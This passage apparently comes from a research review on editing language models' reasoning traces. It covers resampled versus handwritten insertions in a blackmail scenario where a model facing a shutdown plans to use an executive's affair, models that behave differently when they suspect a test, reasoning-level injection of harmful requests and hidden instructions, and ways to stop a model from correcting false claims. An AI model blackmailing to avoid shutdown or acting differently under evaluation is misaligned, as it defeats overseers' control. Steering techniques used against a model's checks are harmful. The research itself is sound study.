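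Boppana and colleagues only read out answers without inserting contrary text, so they didn't test whether a late edit fails to change the answer. Being able to predict an answer early doesn't reliably show that a later edit will fail, as Cox and colleagues found with questions about anachronisms.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, came closer to testing late edits. They made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning and defined the boundary as the sentence that most raised the model's confidence. For gpt-oss-20b, the boundary fell on average 43% to 68% of the way through the trace, depending on the question set, which is close to the maze result. For a Gemma 4 model, it fell only 13% to 23% of the way through.

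Scalena and colleagues describe the change as sharp. On a set of maths problems, gpt-oss-20b's largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, while the same model's preference in the maze settled gradually. Part of the difference may come from how they selected traces. They dropped problems that the model could answer without reasoning and traces where reasoning added little confidence, which favours traces with a big jump. The model may also be unable to work out a maths answer until it does one particular calculation, whereas it can lean towards one of four moves from the beginning.

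They then altered numbers at random in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems and forced the model to give a new answer. They either cut the reasoning off at the boundary and altered numbers in what remained, or kept all of it and altered only numbers after the boundary.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer survived, altered before boundary | Answer survived, altered after boundary |
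|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Late corruption usually failed to change the answer. But the comparison with early corruption exaggerates the difference, because the late condition left all the earlier working intact, while the early condition removed any later steps that might have repaired the damage. Randomly changing numbers is also a much weaker challenge than inserting a sentence that names another answer. And at 50% corruption, 28% of the answers did change. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the text after the boundary has little or no influence on the answer, which seems right for an unedited trace. That text could still influence the answer when an edit makes it conflict with what came before.

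On some tasks the boundary hardly limits an editor. In an arithmetic-style task in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), the models could often give the right answer from the prompt alone, but their forced answers got worse partway through the reasoning. Answers that were right and stayed right mostly appeared near the end. But *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that larger pretrained models are more prone to early confidence, and that traces with early confidence contain more logical flaws. A late correction may therefore be least likely to work on the traces that most need repair.

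Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, provide the best evidence on what models do when text is inserted late in their reasoning and they can continue freely. They changed a condition in a maths or programming problem, let the model reason about the changed version, and then inserted a correction into its reasoning at points from 10% to 90% of the way through. In one programming problem, the correction was that scores ran from 1 to y, not from 0 to y. Only a model that adopted the correction could get the right answer, so accuracy roughly measures the follow rate. However, accuracy also falls when a model accepts the correction and then makes a later mistake.

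Accuracy generally fell as the correction came later, by up to 60%. Many models treated the correction as suspect and went back to the original wording, even though their system prompt included an instruction to expect updates. Adding a few sentences in the model's own voice, saying it had confirmed that the update came from the user, eliminated this failure on the two easier maths sets and reduced it on the harder problems. von Recum and colleagues found the same effect of timing with harmful text, which did more damage early in a trace than late.

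gpt-oss-20b, the model from the maze, was a partial exception. It showed little doubt about the corrections, and on programming problems, with the extra sentences, its accuracy was about the same wherever the correction appeared. This suggests late text can redirect this model even when it is free to keep reasoning. But these corrections were true and were presented as coming from the user. A false sentence about the maze has neither advantage, and the grid in the prompt contradicts it.

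## Choosing between handwritten and model-generated replacement text

Someone editing a trace can write the replacement text by hand, borrow it from another trace, or have the model generate several options and choose one. Two groups of researchers compared handwritten and model-generated text in blackmail scenarios and came to opposite conclusions. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences barely changed what the model eventually did, while sentences from the model itself sometimes stopped the blackmail completely. The other group found that repeatedly inserting handwritten text worked best in most of its tests, and that regenerating the model's own text didn't help.

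Both groups let the model keep reasoning after the edit. That is a harder test than the maze, where the model had to move immediately and one handwritten sentence usually changed its move.

The two groups disagree less than it seems, because they used "resampling" for different procedures. Their different results with handwritten text are harder to explain.

### Having the model write the edit

In the blackmail scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI system at a consulting firm. Alex reads the company's email at 4:53 pm and learns that the new chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, will wipe Alex at 5 pm. Other emails reveal that Johnson is having an affair. The model reasons in private and can then send any emails. GPT-4.1-mini sorts the result into one of six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

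Macar and colleagues wanted sentences that might lead the model away from blackmail. Each sentence had to express one of six things: an alternative, a consequence, doubt, an ethical concern, a pause, or a question about the plan. To make an on-policy edit that expressed doubt, for example, they went through these steps:

1. They cut the trace at the chosen point and kept everything before it.
2. They had the model write a batch of possible next sentences.
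3. They turned each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how closely it matched the meaning they wanted.
4. They kept a candidate that matched and let the model continue from there.

The off-policy edits covered the same six meanings. Some sentences were handwritten, some came from other models' traces, and some came from the same model's traces in other contexts.

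The effects of all three kinds of off-policy sentence clustered near zero. The resampled sentences had larger effects, mostly in the intended direction, and in some cases cut blackmail or whistleblowing by 100%. Those cases are the extreme among many insertions, so they are a poor guide to the typical effect. The researchers first picked the five positions in each trace that seemed to matter most, but they saw a similar pattern at random positions.

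They also compared the text immediately before and after each insertion to see whether the model ignored the inserted sentence, acknowledged it but kept its plan, or changed its plan.

| Scenario and response | Handwritten | Same model, other context | Other model | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: no effect | 24.5% | 27.6% | 26.1% | 11.4% |
| Blackmail: acknowledged | 10.7% | 10.3% | 9.7% | 21.1% |
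| Blackmail: plan shift | 64.7% | 62.0% | 64.2% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing: no effect | 14.0% | 17.8% | 25.7% | 7.1% |
| Whistleblowing: acknowledged | 7.5% | 4.5% | 3.8% | 5.5% |
| Whistleblowing: plan shift | 78.5% | 77.8% | 70.5% | 87.4% |

For blackmail, resampled sentences shifted the plan only slightly more often than handwritten ones (67.4% of cases versus 64.7%). The model ignored resampled sentences less often, but about four fifths of that difference came from cases where it acknowledged the sentence without changing its plan. So these local effects can't explain the much larger gap in final outcomes.

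One likely reason is that the new plan can be as bad as the old one. In one example counted as a plan shift, the model was thinking about Johnson's passcode when the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" The model then considered telling the chief executive and others about Johnson's behavior, so that someone would remove him before the wipe. The inserted sentence made the model reconsider but didn't discourage it from using the affair.

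### "Not me" or "not relevant"

In slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, Macar and colleagues attribute the weak effects to error correction. They say the model ignores or overwrites off-policy text, meaning text that departs from what it would normally write, as "not me" or "not relevant". A more careful writer could do better if the problem is relevance, but handwritten text will always be at a disadvantage if the model rejects it because someone else wrote it.

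The model has no record of who typed a sentence, so resampling can help only through the words it produces. Several of the results suggest that the benefit depends on how well those words fit.

Sentences the same model had written in other contexts matched its style but did no better than handwritten ones. In the blackmail scenario, they were the type of insertion that most often had no effect. One handwritten insertion fit its context poorly. The model was about to list its emails in chronological order when the researchers inserted a question about the consequences of "this action". The question could not undermine a blackmail plan because the model did not have one yet. The model instead considered the consequences of misjudging an email's urgency.

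Results on maths problems give some further support. Handwritten sentences shifted the plan in 64.7% of cases, compared with 55.1% for resampled ones, and the model ignored 9.2% of the handwritten sentences and 32.3% of the resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context. A prompt to check the working, for example, is relevant almost anywhere in a calculation. However, the resampled sentences scored slightly higher on a separate 0–5 scale of local effect (3.84 against 3.49).

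Another of their tests, however, suggests that fit is not simply a matter of probability. They had an AI agent compose the sentences with access to the model's token probabilities, so that it could choose wording the model was likely to produce. If only probability mattered, this should have closed much of the gap, but the agent's sentences still had less effect than resampled ones. The test may not be conclusive, because a sentence like "But I'm not sure" is probable after almost any statement and commits the model to very little.

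The comparison may also favor resampling for a reason unrelated to wording. An experimenter can select a resampled sentence that expresses doubt only at points where the model sometimes writes one, but can insert a handwritten one anywhere. The resampled edits may therefore come disproportionately from points where the model was already uncertain. Inserting the handwritten sentences at those same points would show how much this affects the comparison.

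### Ideas that come back after deletion

Removing a sentence raises a different problem, because the model often writes the same thing again a little later. Macar and colleagues measure this with a score they call resilience. They delete a sentence, regenerate the trace from that point, and find the new sentence closest to it in meaning. If the match is close enough, they cut the trace at that sentence and regenerate again. The score is the number of rounds the idea survives.

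Reappearing ideas also distort measurements of how much a sentence matters. The simpler measure compares the outcomes with the original sentence $S_i$ in place to the outcomes after regeneration, using only runs where the new sentence at that position, $T_i$, has a different meaning:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

Here $A_{S_i}$ is the outcome with the sentence, $A'_{S_i}$ is the outcome after regeneration, and $\not\approx$ means "not similar in meaning". $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

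$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

By this measure, all kinds of sentence in the blackmail traces looked about equally important. The stricter version, "counterfactual++ importance", keeps only runs in which the idea never returns at any later position $j$:

$$\text{importance++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i:\ T_j \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

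Sentences that laid out a plan, such as emailing Johnson to threaten him with exposure, now stood out as more important. Statements about survival scored almost zero on this measure, and they were the easiest to remove, lasting only about one to four rounds in all four models. If half of the runs ended in blackmail, even their highest score, 0.003, would correspond to a change of at most about four percentage points.

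The high score for plans is partly a result of the method. Runs in which no blackmail plan ever appears rarely end in blackmail, so keeping only those runs is close to selecting runs that don't end in blackmail. The low score for survival statements is more convincing, since the same kind of selection would tend to exaggerate their importance. Inserting such statements, whether handwritten or resampled, also left the blackmail rate about the same.

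The result doesn't settle whether self-preservation plays any part, because deleting "My primary goal is survival" leaves the emails about the wipe in the prompt, and the model can respond to those directly. Macar and colleagues call it a null finding and acknowledge that they can't observe what happens inside the network with their method.

### Borrowed reasoning that the model doesn't challenge

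Longer passages of borrowed text can have a large effect, as in the hint transplant. Macar and colleagues moved DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning from a prompt with a professor's hint into one without it. They used only questions on which the hint had raised the share of the wrong answer by more than ten percentage points.

The hinted answer usually became more common gradually as the model received more of the trace, with no single sentence responsible for the increase. The model didn't promptly reject the reasoning, even though the hint had been removed. The bias was apparently spread over many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back and check. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in the traces written with a hint.

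Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. In an earlier post, *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) suggest that the hint goes unmentioned because sentences in a trace mostly help reach an answer, and mentioning the hint may not.

Macar and colleagues' résumé study illustrates how small the effect of a sentence can be. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job, and the researchers measured how much groups of similar sentences in its reasoning changed the chance of a yes. For one résumé, reminders that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance by 7.5 percentage points. For another, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. These were among the largest effects. The model had written the sentences itself, and they were in their natural places, so being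 on-policy clearly isn't enough to give a sentence a large effect. The large effects in the blackmail scenario came from selecting sentences for a particular meaning.

An independent follow-up, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, put the 14B model's biased traces into two much smaller models. One, like the 14B model, had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the other, Qwen3-1.7B, had a different training history.

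| Model receiving the trace | Questions | Hinted answer, no trace | Hinted answer, full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B (original) | 28 | 30% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B | 36 | 29% | 93% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36 | 31% | 77% |

The last column is less surprising given that a trace has more or less stated the answer by its end. Even so, both small models mostly followed reasoning that another model had written. The follow-up also found that 47 entries in the original data covered only 38 different questions. These duplicates make the original sample a little smaller than it appeared, but they are unlikely to change such a large effect.

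As a control, the same researcher transplanted traces in which the 14B model had reasoned to the correct answer. With these, the 1.5B model chose the correct answer 91% of the time, up from 33%, so it seems to follow whatever reasoning it receives. Whether Qwen3-1.7B followed a trace depended more on the question. On seven questions, it followed the correct trace about 98% of the time and the biased one about 15% of the time. On six others, it followed the correct trace 23% of the time and the biased one 97% of the time.

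The follow-up concludes that Qwen3-1.7B was resisting whatever contradicted its existing view, not detecting bias. The seven questions fit this well, since the model had chosen the correct answer 49% of the time and the hinted answer 1% of the time when it answered without a trace. The six questions are less clear, because there it had chosen the hinted answer only 34% of the time. Overall, the model seems to resist foreign text mainly when the text conflicts with the answer it would otherwise have given.

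### Inserting the same text repeatedly

The other group compared three ways of editing a trace while the model was writing it:

- Substitution: software watches for listed phrases, cuts the trace when one appears, and puts a prepared sentence in its place.
- Random insertion: the software adds the same prepared text at random positions, without watching for anything.
- Resampling: when a listed phrase appears, the model rewrites from just before it until the phrase is gone, for up to ten attempts.

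The researchers varied how many edits they allowed per run. Random insertions were about a tenth of a trace apart on average, and changing that spacing made little difference in the blackmail scenario.

The researchers tested the three methods in five settings. One was blackmail, again with DeepSeek R1. Another used a Nemotron model trained to add type hints, which are labels for kinds of data, to its code whenever it recognized a test. The other three involved cheating on programming tasks, behavior under the threat of retraining, and harmful requests. None of the methods had much effect in the harmful-request setting unless the researchers also changed the prompt.

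Random insertion did best in most settings. Substitution was competitive only on the programming tasks, perhaps because the phrases listed for those tasks indicated cheating more reliably than the other lists indicated their targets. Resampling didn't improve results in any of the five settings, however many rounds the researchers allowed.

The prepared text could be direct, as in one example with the Nemotron model. The model's reasoning had linked a company name to tests and begun a sentence with "Wait, but". The software replaced those words with a statement that this was clearly real use and not a test. The model treated the statement as true and wrote its code without type hints.

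The researchers didn't insert neutral text at the same frequency as a control, so part of the reduction in blackmail could have come from interrupting the model's plan every few paragraphs. That explanation is less plausible in settings where success required one particular behavior.

### The same words in the prompt

If handwritten text works, putting it in the prompt might be easier than editing the trace. To test whether editing adds anything, the random-insertion researchers optimized a sentence at the end of the user's message for each setting. Prompting alone had a strong effect, and adding edits improved the results further.

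The prompts may not have been the best possible. The researchers ran each candidate only about five times before choosing the best. A prompt that works 60% of the time has about an 8% chance of succeeding in all five runs, so with several candidates, one could easily look best by luck.

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) reports an earlier and more systematic comparison. Its method, called thinking intervention, adds a short handwritten sentence to the model's reasoning, usually at the start. For example, if the user wants an itinerary without commas, the reasoning begins with a sentence saying that the model should make sure its answer has none.

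One of the tests gives the model a main instruction together with some data, and hides an unrelated instruction in the data. The model should ignore the hidden instruction. The researchers put a reminder of this rule in the prompt, in the reasoning, in both, or in neither. These are the shares of hidden instructions that each model ignored:

| Model | Neither | Prompt only | Reasoning only | Both |
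|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6% | 57.6% | 60.8% | 62.6% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 66.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 36.2% | 31.4% | 43.4% |

Putting the reminder in both the prompt and the reasoning worked best for every model, though some of the benefit may come from giving the rule twice. Testing a prompt with two reminders would help check this. When the reminder appeared in only one place, the reasoning was better than the prompt for two models, worse for one and equal for the other. On a test of following instructions such as the comma rule, thinking intervention improved accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points over the plain prompt, but by only 1.9 over a prompt with a reminder.

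The researchers explain their gains with attention maps, which show how heavily a model draws on each earlier token as it writes. While reasoning, the models drew mostly on their own reasoning and much less on the prompt. This may well contribute to the gains, but if it were the full explanation, a reminder would always work better in the reasoning than in the prompt, and for QwQ-32B it worked worse.

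The clearest effect was on safety. In one test, the R1-Qwen models refused fewer than 20% of unsafe requests. Starting their reasoning with a sentence about being a helpful, respectful and honest assistant raised the refusal rate by about 40 percentage points, and the larger models remained almost as willing to answer harmless questions. The sentence worked less well in the middle or near the end of the reasoning, and late corrections were also less effective in other experiments.

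It made little difference whether the sentence used "you" or "I" for the model. Models don't normally call themselves "you" in their reasoning, so if they discounted text that didn't sound like their own, the second-person version should have had less effect. This is one more reason to think that handwritten sentences in the blackmail scenario failed because they didn't fit or were too vague.

None of this directly contradicts Macar and colleagues. A sentence at the start of the reasoning comes before the model has begun a plan that could conflict with it. Most of the sentences inserted here also described something definite to do, usually something the user wanted too.

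### What could explain the conflict

Resampling failed in the random-insertion study, and this is the easier result to explain. The study rejected certain phrases and accepted whatever else the model wrote. For blackmail, the rejected phrases included words like "leverage" and "pressure", but a model can threaten someone without using either. Macar and colleagues instead searched for a sentence with the meaning they wanted and discarded the rest.

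An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that, at some point in a trace, 2% of the model's possible next sentences express doubt about the plan. Another 40% contain a listed word. Rejecting those leaves doubt in

$$\frac{0.02}{1-0.40} \approx 3.3\%$$

of the remaining sentences, while selecting for doubt raises the share to 100%. If blackmail follows 10% of the time after a doubting sentence and 60% of the time after any other, rejection lowers the blackmail rate from 59.0% to 58.3%, and selection lowers it to 10%. Both procedures insert text that the model wrote, but only one of them changes the direction of the reasoning by much. The random-insertion researchers themselves observed that resampling mostly gave them the same behavior in different phrasing. The resilience results would lead one to expect this, since plans tend to come back after someone deletes them.

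The handwritten results are harder to reconcile. The two groups differed in how often they inserted text and in what the text said, which may explain the disagreement. Position probably doesn't explain it, because Macar and colleagues got similar results at random positions. The choice of model probably doesn't either, at least for blackmail, where both groups used versions of DeepSeek R1.

Repetition alone could turn a weak edit into a useful one. If each insertion had an independent 10% chance of turning the model away from blackmail for good, five insertions would succeed with probability

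$$1-(1-0.10)^5 \approx 41\%$$

Real insertions aren't independent, and a model that has disregarded an inserted sentence once may do so again. But a model can easily override a single sentence, and the hint transplant also suggests that small influences accumulate.

The wording could matter even more. The handwritten sentences from Macar and colleagues mostly raised a question or a doubt and left the model to decide what to do about it. The prepared text in the Nemotron example supplied the conclusion, as did the maze sentence, which named the move, and most of the sentences in the thinking-intervention tests.

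One experiment could separate these explanations. It would use a single blackmail prompt and a single version of DeepSeek R1, and insert text only at points where the model sometimes expresses doubt unprompted. At each point, the experimenter would try five kinds of sentence:

- a resampled sentence that expresses doubt
- a general handwritten doubt, like those in the original study
- a handwritten doubt about the specific plan the model has just described
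- a handwritten decision not to use the affair
- a neutral sentence

Each kind of sentence would be inserted once in some runs and five times in others, and the same judge would score every outcome. If the specific handwritten doubt had as much effect as the resampled one, the original gap would be explained by how well the sentence fits the reasoning around it. If only the handwritten decision worked, the strength of the wording would matter most. If all the handwritten sentences had little effect once but a large effect when repeated, the number of insertions would explain most of the conflict. If resampled sentences still had more effect than equally specific handwritten ones, inserted at the same points and equally often, Macar and colleagues would be right that handwriting is a poor way to edit this kind of reasoning.

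## When models correct an inserted error

A model that can keep reasoning after an edit may notice the error and reject it. The blackmail experiments offer little evidence on this, because most of the inserted sentences were doubts and suggestions, which are hard to call true or false. Von Recum and colleagues found that open reasoning models nearly always got back to the right answer on maths, science and logic problems, where an inserted claim can be plainly wrong.

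### Seven disruptions

The study used 600 competition maths problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic puzzles. Nine open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, had each solved every one of them. The researchers cut each model's own correct trace about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through and disturbed it in one of seven ways:

- adding one correct step written by another model
- paraphrasing everything up to the cut
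- scattering random characters through the last step until it was unreadable
- replacing the last step with an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia
- adding a wrong step
- adding a made-up mathematical fact
- replacing the last step with the opening of reasoning about an unrelated topic

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, wrote the paraphrases, the extra steps, the false facts and the unrelated openings. The original model then continued freely from each disturbed trace eight times, producing about 2.9 million continuations in total.

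### How often the models recovered

The main score is majority robustness. If $K$ of the $N = 8$ continuations reach the right answer, the model counts as robust on that trace when

$$K \ge \lfloor N/2 \rfloor + 1 = 5$$

This is a lenient test. A model whose continuations are right 80% of the time on some problem will pass on that problem about 94% of the time. An agent usually acts only once, so the share of single continuations that come out right is more relevant to it. The study's detailed results appear to give that share. These are the figures for maths, with "early" meaning a cut at 10% and "late" a cut at 90%:

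| Model | Correct step, early | False fact, early | False fact, late | Paraphrase, early | Paraphrase, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4% | 99.6% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 98.8% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 83.2% | 97.1% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 81.3% | 96.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 91.9% | 93.3% | 94.3% | 91.3% | 91.8% |
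| R1-Llama-8B | 93.3% | 94.5% | 99.1% | 77.9% | 96.2% |
| Nemotron-8B | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.8% | 80.4% | 94.4% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 98.4% | 98.9% | 86.3% | 97.3% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1% | 82.9% | 93.7% | 79.1% | 94.5% |

The smallest model was clearly the worst at recovering from a false fact. Above 7 billion parameters, size matters much less than the choice of model. Most models also did better when the disturbance came late, which is unsurprising, since most of the correct working was already in the trace for them to continue. QwQ-32B was an exception when the disturbance was the Wikipedia paragraph. It was right 84.7% of the time when the paragraph came early and 76.5% when it came late.

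The study reports no control in which the models continued from their own unedited traces. A model that has solved a problem once won't solve it every time, so some of these failures probably have nothing to do with the edit. The nearest thing to a control is the added correct step, and the models did almost as well with the false fact as with that step. R1-Llama-8B did slightly better with the false fact.

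Recovery depended much more on the model that continued the trace than on the one that had written it. When von Recum and colleagues had QwQ-32B continue disturbed traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B's majority robustness was 97.1%. The smaller model reached only 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's traces.

The strong models also stayed mostly accurate when errors were inserted repeatedly. On the logic puzzles, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy went from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five, and R1-Llama-8B's from 95.0% to 88.1%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 63.4% to 45.6%. Repeated handwritten text worked well in the blackmail scenario, but whatever made it effective there apparently doesn't carry over to wrong steps in a puzzle.

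### Two inserted passages that a model rejected

One of the maths problems asks for a two-digit number. Putting a 5 in front of it makes a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. With $N$ for the number,

$$500 + N = 9N - 12$$

so $N = 64$. von Recum and colleagues disturbed R1-Qwen-14B's trace on this problem at the 30% mark.

In one version, the inserted error was a claim that nine times any two-digit number is always 10 less than the number you get by putting a 5 in front. The model's next words were "Wait, no, that's not quite right," and it went back to the problem, restated the relationship correctly and continued from there. This error was fairly easy to catch because it contradicts the question, and following it would give 61.25, which isn't a two-digit number.

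In another version, the inserted text was about the American government's power to end slavery. The model again began with "Wait", then wrote that the text was about the Civil War while its problem was about a two-digit number, and that it should refocus.

The model took longer to abandon an unrelated opening written in its own style. After a sentence about bias in machine learning, it gave an example about facial recognition before noticing that it had gone off topic.

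### Doubt as a way back

To see how common such reactions were, the researchers had a language model judge whether each of the 20 sentences after an edit suggested that the earlier reasoning was wrong or irrelevant. In unedited traces, 15.3% of sentences did. The share rose sharply right after most kinds of edit, more for noise and errors than for a correct step, and returned to normal within about five sentences. The model's classifications agreed well with those of four human annotators.

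Traces that ended in the right answer contained slightly more doubt than the others. This is weak evidence that doubt causes recovery, since a model that is better at noticing errors might both express more doubt and get more answers right. As a better test, the researchers added doubt themselves by appending the word "Wait" to each edit on the logic puzzles. They then measured the change in majority robustness, averaged over the models.

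| Edit | Gain from "Wait", early | Gain from "Wait", late |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated opening | 20.5 points | 6.7 points |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Paraphrase | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Random characters | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| False fact | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Wrong step | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Correct step | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The word helped most with errors that the models had been slow to question on their own. It made little difference for false facts and wrong steps, because the models already corrected most of those without it.

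Appending "Wait" after an error helps models without special reasoning training much more than it helps reasoning models. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) places errors in a model's own output and checks whether the model corrects them. On one set of grade-school maths errors, appending "Wait" raised average accuracy for models without this training from about 18% to 80%. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model in the same benchmark, didn't need the addition because "Wait," was already its most common first word after an error.

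Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, had four ordinary open models state their confidence after every step of a maths solution, then changed the stated confidence before they continued. At a step where the model had made a mistake, writing in 10% instead of 95% raised the rate of correction by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, depending on the model. At a correct step, inserted doubt led models to abandon good reasoning and cut the share of solved problems by up to 22.8 points. The "Wait" after a correct step did no such damage in the table above, perhaps because it only prompts the model to check the step, while a confidence of 10% implies that the step is wrong.

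Words like "wait" or "but" are also a poor sign that a model is reconsidering. Scalena and colleagues found that sentences opening with such words are about equally common before and after a model's answer settles.

### Why a faithful paraphrase did more harm

In the maths table, R1-Qwen-14B scored about 18 percentage points lower with the early paraphrase than with an added correct step, even though the paraphrase was supposed to keep every piece of the original reasoning. With the false fact, it scored no lower than with the correct step. The same pattern holds for R1-Qwen-32B, R1-Llama-8B, Nemotron-8B and R1-Qwen-7B.

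von Recum and colleagues put this down to lost doubt. The share of doubtful sentences was 0.068 in the paraphrased text and 0.076 in what the models wrote after it, about half the normal rate. The paraphrase had turned hesitant notes into confident prose, and the models carried on in the same manner. They also stopped sooner. For seven of the nine models, the trace came out 22% to 62% shorter than the original.

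Bad paraphrasing that lost part of the argument is probably not the main reason accuracy fell. GPT-5.1 compared 100 paraphrases with the originals in each subject and judged 93% equivalent in maths, 92% in logic and 98% in science. If lost content were the main problem, accuracy should have fallen least in science, but the early paraphrase caused some of its largest drops there. In science, R1-Qwen-14B was right 70.1% of the time after the paraphrase and 90.0% after a false fact, and the figures for R1-Llama-8B were 55.5% and 76.0%.

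The comparison also isn't quite fair because the paraphrase replaced everything up to the cut, while the other edits changed only one step. But the harm was greatest at the 10% mark, where the paraphrase replaced the least text. That fits the idea that an early paraphrase influences everything that follows, though a late one also leaves the model more correct working to rely on.

Style can't fully explain this, since EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B wrote shorter traces after a paraphrase and lost almost no accuracy. On the logic puzzles, R1-Qwen-1.5B did better after an early paraphrase (72.8%) than after an added correct step (64.6%). Maybe a tidier account of the problem helps a very small model more than its own habit of checking does. The explanation would be much more secure if a paraphrase that kept all the expressions of doubt turned out to do no harm.

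The very short traces in the 2023 tests, where paraphrasing hardly mattered, probably contained few second thoughts to remove.

The safest way to repair or shorten a trace is probably to change only what needs changing and leave the rest in the model's own words, including any apparent hesitation. Adding one "Wait" afterwards won't make up for removing all the hesitation, judging by the three points it gained on logic puzzles. Someone who wants to keep the model from correcting a false claim might remove the hesitation from the surrounding text, so that the model is less inclined to check the claim. That seems plausible, but the study never combined a paraphrase with an error.

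### What recovery costs

Even when the final answer is right, the model can write a lot of extra text to reach it. Von Recum and colleagues compared the length of each disturbed trace, excluding the inserted text, with the length of the original.

A false fact made the trace 11% to 21% longer for seven of the nine models, and a wrong step made it 9% to 20% longer. The Wikipedia paragraph made it 53% to 167% longer, although it contained no claims about the problem. Perhaps a model can check a wrong statement and move on, while irrelevant text contains nothing to check and may prompt the model to start over.

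The other two models raise the overall averages. R1-Qwen-1.5B wrote more than seven times its original length after the Wikipedia paragraph. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times its original length after almost any edit, even a correct step, so its extra text is unlikely to come from correcting an error. The average for the Wikipedia paragraph is around 230% across all nine models, but about 110% without these two.

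An experimenter who records only the final answer would miss these corrections. A longer reasoning trace is a sign that an edit had some effect, even if it didn't change the answer.

### Openings that were hard to escape

A study from the year before came to a much gloomier conclusion. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, put unhelpful text at the very start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They tested versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 2,064 questions in maths, science and programming, using four kinds of opening:

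- Uninformative: rambling that never mentions the problem.
- Irrelevant: reasoning about some other question, for instance one on photosynthesis when the task is about a polynomial.
- Misdirecting: reasoning about a slightly altered question, such as the polynomial's value at 6 when the task asks for its value at 8.
- Incorrect: reasoning about the right question that ends in a wrong answer.

All four types of inserted text lowered accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of its original value. Yet when Yang and colleagues showed the models the same texts and asked whether each one was useful for the question, the larger models recognised the irrelevant ones almost perfectly. They were much worse at recognising incorrect reasoning.

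Larger models were also worse at recovering from an irrelevant opening cut to a tenth of its length. After such openings, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, and two other model families showed a similar trend. The researchers read 30 failures and 30 successes from the 70-billion-parameter model. In 28 failures, the model continued with the irrelevant topic. In 29 failures, it stopped at least once to check its work, but only checked a detail of the wrong problem. In 16 successes, it detected that it was answering the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question only after the reasoning had ended, and in five it guessed correctly.

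Ending the inserted text with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points for incorrect openings and full-length misdirecting ones, and by 2 to 13 points for the rest. For the first two types, accuracy still reached at most about half of its level without any insertion. An instruction in the prompt to look out for mistakes made almost no difference.

Yang and colleagues also inserted a harmful request, with a few words justifying it, into the model's reasoning while the user asked something harmless. The smallest model in each family was the least likely to answer the harmful request. But when the attack came in the user's message, the larger DeepSeek models resisted better than the smaller ones. A model's resistance to bad text in its prompt therefore does not reliably predict its resistance to the same text in its reasoning.

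Several differences in design help explain why the two studies disagree. In the later study, every model could see at least a tenth of its own correct reasoning before the disturbance, whereas in the earlier one it could see none. The later study mostly inserted a sentence or a paragraph, while the full-length openings in the earlier one were entire traces that often already contained a final answer. The incorrect traces came from a small DeepSeek model's real mistakes, which may be more convincing than errors that another model makes up on request. The 2025 questions also included many that the models couldn't reliably solve in the first place.

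von Recum and colleagues consider the earlier setup less realistic because it contains none of the model's own reasoning. That's fair if the question is how models cope with a slip or a bad tool result partway through. But someone who transplants a whole trace into an agent is doing much the same thing as the 2025 study, and should expect the model to recover less often.

The results agree quite well where the two designs are most similar. EXAONE-Deep-32B, which recovered from 99% of early false facts in maths, got only 48.7% right after an early unrelated opening, and 41.0% on the logic puzzles. R1-Qwen-14B fell to 64.8% on those puzzles. These models are good at rejecting a wrong statement about the current problem but much worse at detecting that the problem has changed.

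### Harder problems and judgement calls

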